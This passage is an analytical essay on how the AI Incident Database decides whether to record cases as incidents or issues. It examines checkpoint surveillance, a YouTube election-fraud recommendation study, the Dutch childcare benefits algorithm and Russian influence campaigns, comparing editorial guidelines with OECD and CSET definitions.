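Paeth and colleagues wrote that they would harmonise the database's issues with the OECD's hazards, and expected "hazard" to become the dominant term. Renaming the category would not be enough to align the two, because their contents would still differ unless the editors also moved near harms out of the incident collection. The October 2026 guide still calls the category "issue", although it uses "hazard" to explain what an issue is. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and its working definition, like the database's, includes near misses.

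### Does the lower tier understate surveillance?

Filing the checkpoint reports as issues would have implied that the harm had not yet happened or had not been detected. That is hard to accept for a person whose face is already in a military database. Waiting for a misidentification would also make an incident hard to prove, because the military holds the records that would reveal the error. Under that standard, a highly accurate system might never count as an incident, however much it restricted people's lives.

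The lower tier also has practical drawbacks. The database lists deployers and harmed parties in its incident records, so a report filed only as an issue doesn't add to the count of incidents in which, say, an army is the deployer. Researchers who download only the incidents will miss the report.

McGregor and colleagues defended the issue category by pointing out that it would stop such reports from being "totally excluded". People can search issues alongside incidents, and editors can create an incident later if new evidence appears. Paeth and colleagues noted that annotators often can't tell whether an intangible harm definitely occurred or only might have, which is a reason for caution about such harms.

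This defence is convincing if the reports would otherwise be rejected, but much weaker if they could qualify as incidents, as the database's own principles suggest. Editors record allegations without ruling on them, and Amnesty International plainly alleges a present violation of rights. The uncertainty about intangible harm is also smaller than it might seem, since former soldiers have described taking the photographs and people dispute only whether taking them was wrong.

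The editors already had a way to handle that kind of dispute. In the same roundup that listed Incident 368, Schwartz and Lam described Incident 377, in which Weibo's moderation software had trouble detecting slang that Chinese users had adopted to avoid censorship. The record named Weibo and the Chinese government as the harmed parties. In a note, an editor explained that this was not a claim about whether anyone should prevent such an incident from recurring. The same approach would let the database record harm to people under surveillance without taking a side in the politics of the checkpoints.

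It is harder to decide where to stop counting deployments as incidents. Face scanners at an airport, for example, are a bounded deployment that makes a decision about each traveller, and someone could allege that they violate passengers' privacy. Atherton and McGregor require a harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, but they don't say how serious an intrusion on privacy must be. Cameras that a government has bought but not yet switched on still clearly belong in the issue category. Once the cameras are running, editors decide case by case under the guide.

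## Recommendation systems, welfare algorithms and influence campaigns as diffuse harms

Editors can identify the people whose faces are scanned at a checkpoint, but for some harms they can't identify who was affected. Paeth and colleagues asked what a database should do when harm is "an emergent effect distributed across thousands of people" and may be invisible in any one person's case. They answered that the AI Incident Database's editors index such cases as incidents, and added that these are perhaps the hardest incidents to analyse and to compare with others.

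The paper appeared online in 2024 and in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in April 2025. The October 2026 guide by Atherton and McGregor, who both also worked on the paper, is stricter. They presume that an aggregate claim is not an incident if editors cannot break it down into identifiable events and it doesn't describe a bounded episode. They treat a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an issue, the database's lower category, until someone can establish the underlying incidents. They don't list this rule as new in Version 2, so they may see it as clarifying existing practice. The rule would still probably change the outcome for one of the paper's main examples.

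### YouTube and the 2020 election

In *Incident 348*, YouTube allegedly recommended election fraud videos disproportionately to users who already doubted that the 2020 US presidential election was legitimate. The allegation comes from *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden* (Bisbee, Brown and colleagues, 2022), which studied 361 American YouTube users between 29 October and 8 December 2020.

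Someone who clicks on videos about election fraud will probably see more of them, so the researchers told participants what to click to separate the effect of YouTube's software from that of people's own choices. Each person logged in to their own account, started from a randomly assigned video and moved through 20 videos by a fixed rule, such as always choosing the second recommendation. A browser extension recorded every list of recommendations. Participants then answered questions about the election, such as how concerned they were about fraudulent ballots on a scale from 0 to 100.

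If a doubter and a non-doubter started from the same video and followed the same rule, any difference in their recommendations should reflect what YouTube had already inferred about them. The researchers used a statistical model to sort videos into topics by their titles, descriptions and tags, and so identified those about fraud. The most sceptical participants received about 12 recommendations for fraud videos and the least sceptical about 4, according to *YouTube More Likely to Direct Election-Fraud Videos to Users Already Skeptical*, a summary from CSMaP, the New York University centre that ran the study. That is three times as many, but the eight extra videos were only about 2% of the roughly 410 recommendations each person saw.

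Many of the videos "about fraud" did not endorse the idea that the election was stolen. When Bisbee and colleagues labelled 6,006 videos by hand, they found 147 that endorsed Donald Trump's claims of fraud, 208 that reported them neutrally and 380 that refuted them. The rest were irrelevant. They labelled the videos in 2021, after YouTube had begun removing election misinformation, so they probably missed some of the most extreme ones. Most of the additional recommendations to doubters were for videos that endorsed the claims or reported them neutrally.

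The participants were mostly Democrats, younger and better educated than the American population. Bisbee and colleagues therefore warned against using the results to estimate how much misinformation was on YouTube. But using real accounts was a strength. Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), who later audited YouTube with 99 participants, described tests with real users as rare.

The study is good evidence that the software treated doubters differently, but much weaker evidence that this harmed them. Bisbee and colleagues wrote only that the videos "may have reinforced their concerns". They also argued that participants spent too little time on any video for it to influence them. They needed this argument because participants took the survey after seeing the videos, so the recommendations could have caused the doubts. If they are right, any harm fell on other YouTube users, who chose what to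 watch and were not in the study.

Paeth and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the recommendations directly harmed the people who received them, and that the danger to society depends on accepting polarising political discourse as a harm in itself. The incident record, however, lists sceptical YouTube users as the harmed party and doesn't mention society. Its three reports are the journal article, the research centre's page about it and a news story, so they all depend on one study.

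The database still lists the case as an incident, but an editor who received the study today would probably file it as an issue. Atherton and McGregor classify aggregate studies as issues when the studies report a pattern without event-level cases. One could argue that this study is an incident, because it covers one platform and one subject over about six weeks, and the researchers recorded the individual recommendations. The guide also recognises a harmful recommendation as a way for an AI system to be implicated. But the editor would still need a documented adverse consequence. *Incident 305*, in which an advocacy group alleged that YouTube drove people towards climate misinformation, may have the same weakness.

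The current listing is weak evidence of how the editors would decide now. Atherton and McGregor apply the new guide to new incidents and to those that editors are revising. They want any broad historical cleanup to be a planned project with a defined scope and a recoverable record of changes. Their cleanup priorities are mainly duplicate names and poor tags, and they don't ask anyone to test every old incident against the five questions. Society-level cases accepted under the earlier approach will therefore remain beside newer cases that editors judged more strictly. A researcher who counted society-level cases by year could wrongly conclude that diffuse harm had become less common.

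### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case has identifiable victims but uncertain dates. *Incident 101* describes a childcare benefits system that falsely accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because an algorithm treated a second nationality as a risk factor. One attached report puts the number at 26,000 families since 2013. Many children went into foster care, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Dachwitz reported in *Childcare benefits scandal* that the Dutch government also had to pay a €2.75 million fine because the tax authority had used nationality data unlawfully for years.

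Paeth and colleagues used the scandal to illustrate what they call temporal ambiguity. They could not tell exactly when the problematic algorithm entered the decision process. They also could not say when the harm ended, because a family's debts and separation may continue long after an official admits the mistake.

The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 1 September 2018. The scandal came to public attention that year, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), but the harm began earlier. One attached report describes a mother of three who received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008.

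For an ongoing episode, Atherton and McGregor ask for the date when harm first occurred and accept the date of the first public report only as a fallback, so an editor revising the record would have good reason to look for a date in or before 2013. The mother's letter may not be enough, because the editor would also need evidence that the algorithm contributed to the demand. The uncertain end date matters less because a record needs only one date.

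The scandal would probably qualify under the current rules whatever its date, because the families are an identifiable cohort who received accusations and demands for money. The but-for test is somewhat harder, because Amnesty International also blames harsh rules, rigid interpretations of the law and ruthless recovery policies, under which a missing signature could lead to an accusation of fraud. Officials could have ruined families this way without software. But if the algorithm helped decide which families came under suspicion, it was implicated in the harm to them.

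Editors also have to choose between one record for the whole scandal and a record for each family. Under the current guide, they could keep the general record and add one for a particular family, as long as that family's case was independently documented and useful to find separately.

The present record may be too broad in another respect. Two of its six reports concern a welfare algorithm in Rotterdam, which the consulting firm Accenture developed and the city later took over. This was a different system with a different operator, so under the guide it should probably be a separate incident linked to this one.

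### Russian influence campaigns

Influence campaigns often lack both a clear set of victims and clear dates. The editors have covered them in records that vary widely in breadth.

*Incident 755*, the narrowest of the paper's examples, is a purported deepfake about Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. In the video, a man posing as an employee of a French luxury car dealership claims that she bought a $4.8 million Bugatti. CBS News' *Deepfake targets Ukraine's first lady Olena Zelenksa* reported that the video had received millions of views and belonged to a Russian disinformation campaign. The record would very probably qualify as an incident today, because it concerns a particular video and false claims about a named person. Its date may need correcting. The editors chose 3 July 2024, but according to an attached report, the story appeared on a French website on 1 July.

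Incident 585 covers a whole campaign in Latin America. The US State Department alleged that Russian companies used local writers to produce stories and AI chatbots to amplify them on social media. Atherton and McGregor accept a bounded campaign as an incident if AI materially helped to create, target or distribute deceptive content tied to harm, including political or epistemic harm. This campaign probably qualifies because it has named operators, a region and a common aim. The evidence of harm is less specific, since the State Department's announcement partly described what the campaign planned to do.

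The broadest record, *Incident 602*, covers Russian efforts to weaken Western support for Ukraine. In a note, an editor calls it a "catch-all" and concedes that not all such events fit the database's criteria neatly. The editor explains that journalists often merge many small events into one transnational story and leave out the details needed for separate records.

The seven reports are only loosely related. Their subjects include bots on Twitter, propaganda in Eastern Europe and efforts to influence Americans. Three date from 2022, although the editors dated the incident to October 2023. According to the headline of another, AI helped *uncover* Russian disinformation in Hungary.

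Incident 602 would probably not qualify as a single incident under the October guide, which calls for separate records when campaigns have materially different operators, targets, periods or chains of operation. An editor could create incidents for the well-documented campaigns and file the remaining material as an issue. But the guide permits exceptions with a brief explanation, and the note already explains why the editors grouped the reports.

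Atherton edited all three records before co-writing the current guide, so the guide's rule on campaigns may well reflect this experience. The Zelenska video is a good example of an event that merits its own record in addition to the wider campaign's. The editors link the video's record to one with 36 reports about an American in Russia who reportedly used AI tools and a fake news network to spread disinformation.

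### Can society be the victim of a bounded event?

Atherton and McGregor accept that AI can harm a social system as well as a person or organisation. They also list "epistemic integrity", meaning people's ability to know, verify or reason from reliable information, as an interest that an incident can harm. But they still require a specific event, which is compatible with recognising these harms if the cause has to be bounded but its effects can spread. For example, one fake video can mislead people in many countries. But YouTube's recommendation system ranks videos continuously, so it is hard to say where one event stops and the next begins.

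The definition of epistemic integrity also requires the people affected to be a "bounded audience, institution, or process". Incident 755 lists epistemic integrity alongside the general publics of Ukraine, the United States and the European Union, though it is difficult to see the EU's whole population as a bounded audience.

Atherton and McGregor don't explain how to measure damage to public knowledge, either. Millions of views show that the Zelenska video reached people, but not that they believed it. The guide's advice on chatbot outages, that scale is no substitute for harm, seems to apply here too. The damage to Zelenska's reputation is therefore a safer reason for including the case than the video's effect on public knowledge.

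Requiring an event is practical because another editor can check the event's date and sources and tell whether a new article is about the same event. Without this requirement, the YouTube study could count as one incident, one for each of its 361 participants, or one for each recommendation.

A common unit also lets researchers combine databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merged records from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and a third collection into a set of 1,901 incidents. It followed the AI Incident Database in counting one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, and kept only cases in which harm had occurred.

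The drawback is that a harm can be real even when it can't be traced to particular victims. Suppose 10,000 women apply for jobs at one company, and biased software reduces the share invited to an interview from 10% to 9%. About 100 women lose an interview, but nobody can say which ones. A statistical study could be more reliable evidence of the harm than a newspaper story about one rejected applicant, but an editor following the rule on aggregate harm might file the study as an issue.

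The editor might reach the opposite result. Under the guidance on employment decisions, a ranking of an identifiable cohort can be an incident, and the company's female applicants are such a cohort. This seems the better reading if the study concerns one employer's system, because the deployment has clear limits and the company made a decision about every applicant. If the study found the same disparity across the job market, not tied to a particular employer or system, the disparity would probably remain an issue.

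As with the checkpoints, that label is misleading when the harm is already happening. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, distinguish hazards from "standing conditions", their term for ongoing harms across large populations with no clear beginning or end. They were studying when laws such as the EU AI Act should trigger a response, and tested their criteria against ten cases. In cases of cumulative deepfakes and of psychological harm from chatbots, they found that the but-for question had no answer for a single interaction, and they could assess severity only after grouping the interactions together.

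Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from financial services. Banks compare fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. A regulator could respond in the same way when the rate or severity of a harm from AI changes abnormally. This would handle continuous harm better than waiting for a single event, but it needs regular data. Most of that data belongs to AI companies, and the AI Incident Database could not apply the method using news articles.

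*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what people monitor, report and investigate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that AI harms are so underreported that even a database that counts some incidents more than once probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm.

Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that the database is likely to overrepresent spectacular events, prominent companies, wealthy countries and English-language reporting. It may underrepresent harms to marginalised groups, harms inside private organisations and harms "unfolding as ordinary administration". The Dutch scandal began this way, with official letters and demands for repayment, and took years to become news. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to search local outlets and sources in other languages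 when they can. This should help editors find harms that someone has already reported, but not those where the victims themselves don't know that an algorithm caused the harm.

### Wider and narrower definitions

Paeth and colleagues also discuss the broader idea of "algorithmic troubles", which Meunier, Gray and Ricci proposed in 2021. These are events caused by particular algorithmic systems that provoke anxiety or concern about how the systems work. The YouTube case would easily qualify, since nobody would have to prove that the recommendations harmed anyone. But this approach depends even more on publicity, because it could include an unfounded scare and would miss a harmful system that nobody had noticed, such as the Dutch algorithm in its early years.

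CSET, the Georgetown centre whose annotators classify the database's incidents, has a narrower definition. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, it has four parts: a person or other entity that was affected, an actual or potential harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and what that system did. A direct link is a stricter requirement than the database's, which is that the system be "implicated". But CSET counts intangible harms, such as violations of civil rights or democratic norms, and potential harms, as well as physical injury and financial loss.

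Some incidents that the editors accepted don't meet this definition. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gráficos CSETv1* page, 59 of 82 annotated incidents in information and communication met it, as did 9 of 13 in public administration, 14 of 16 in law enforcement and 6 of 15 in education. The page doesn't show why individual cases failed, so we can't tell from these figures how often diffuse harm was the reason.

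CSET's annotators noted financial and intangible harm in the Dutch case. The YouTube record has no CSET classification. An annotator could identify YouTube's software and link the recommendations to its behaviour, but would have trouble with the first part of the definition, because the study doesn't identify anyone who experienced harm.
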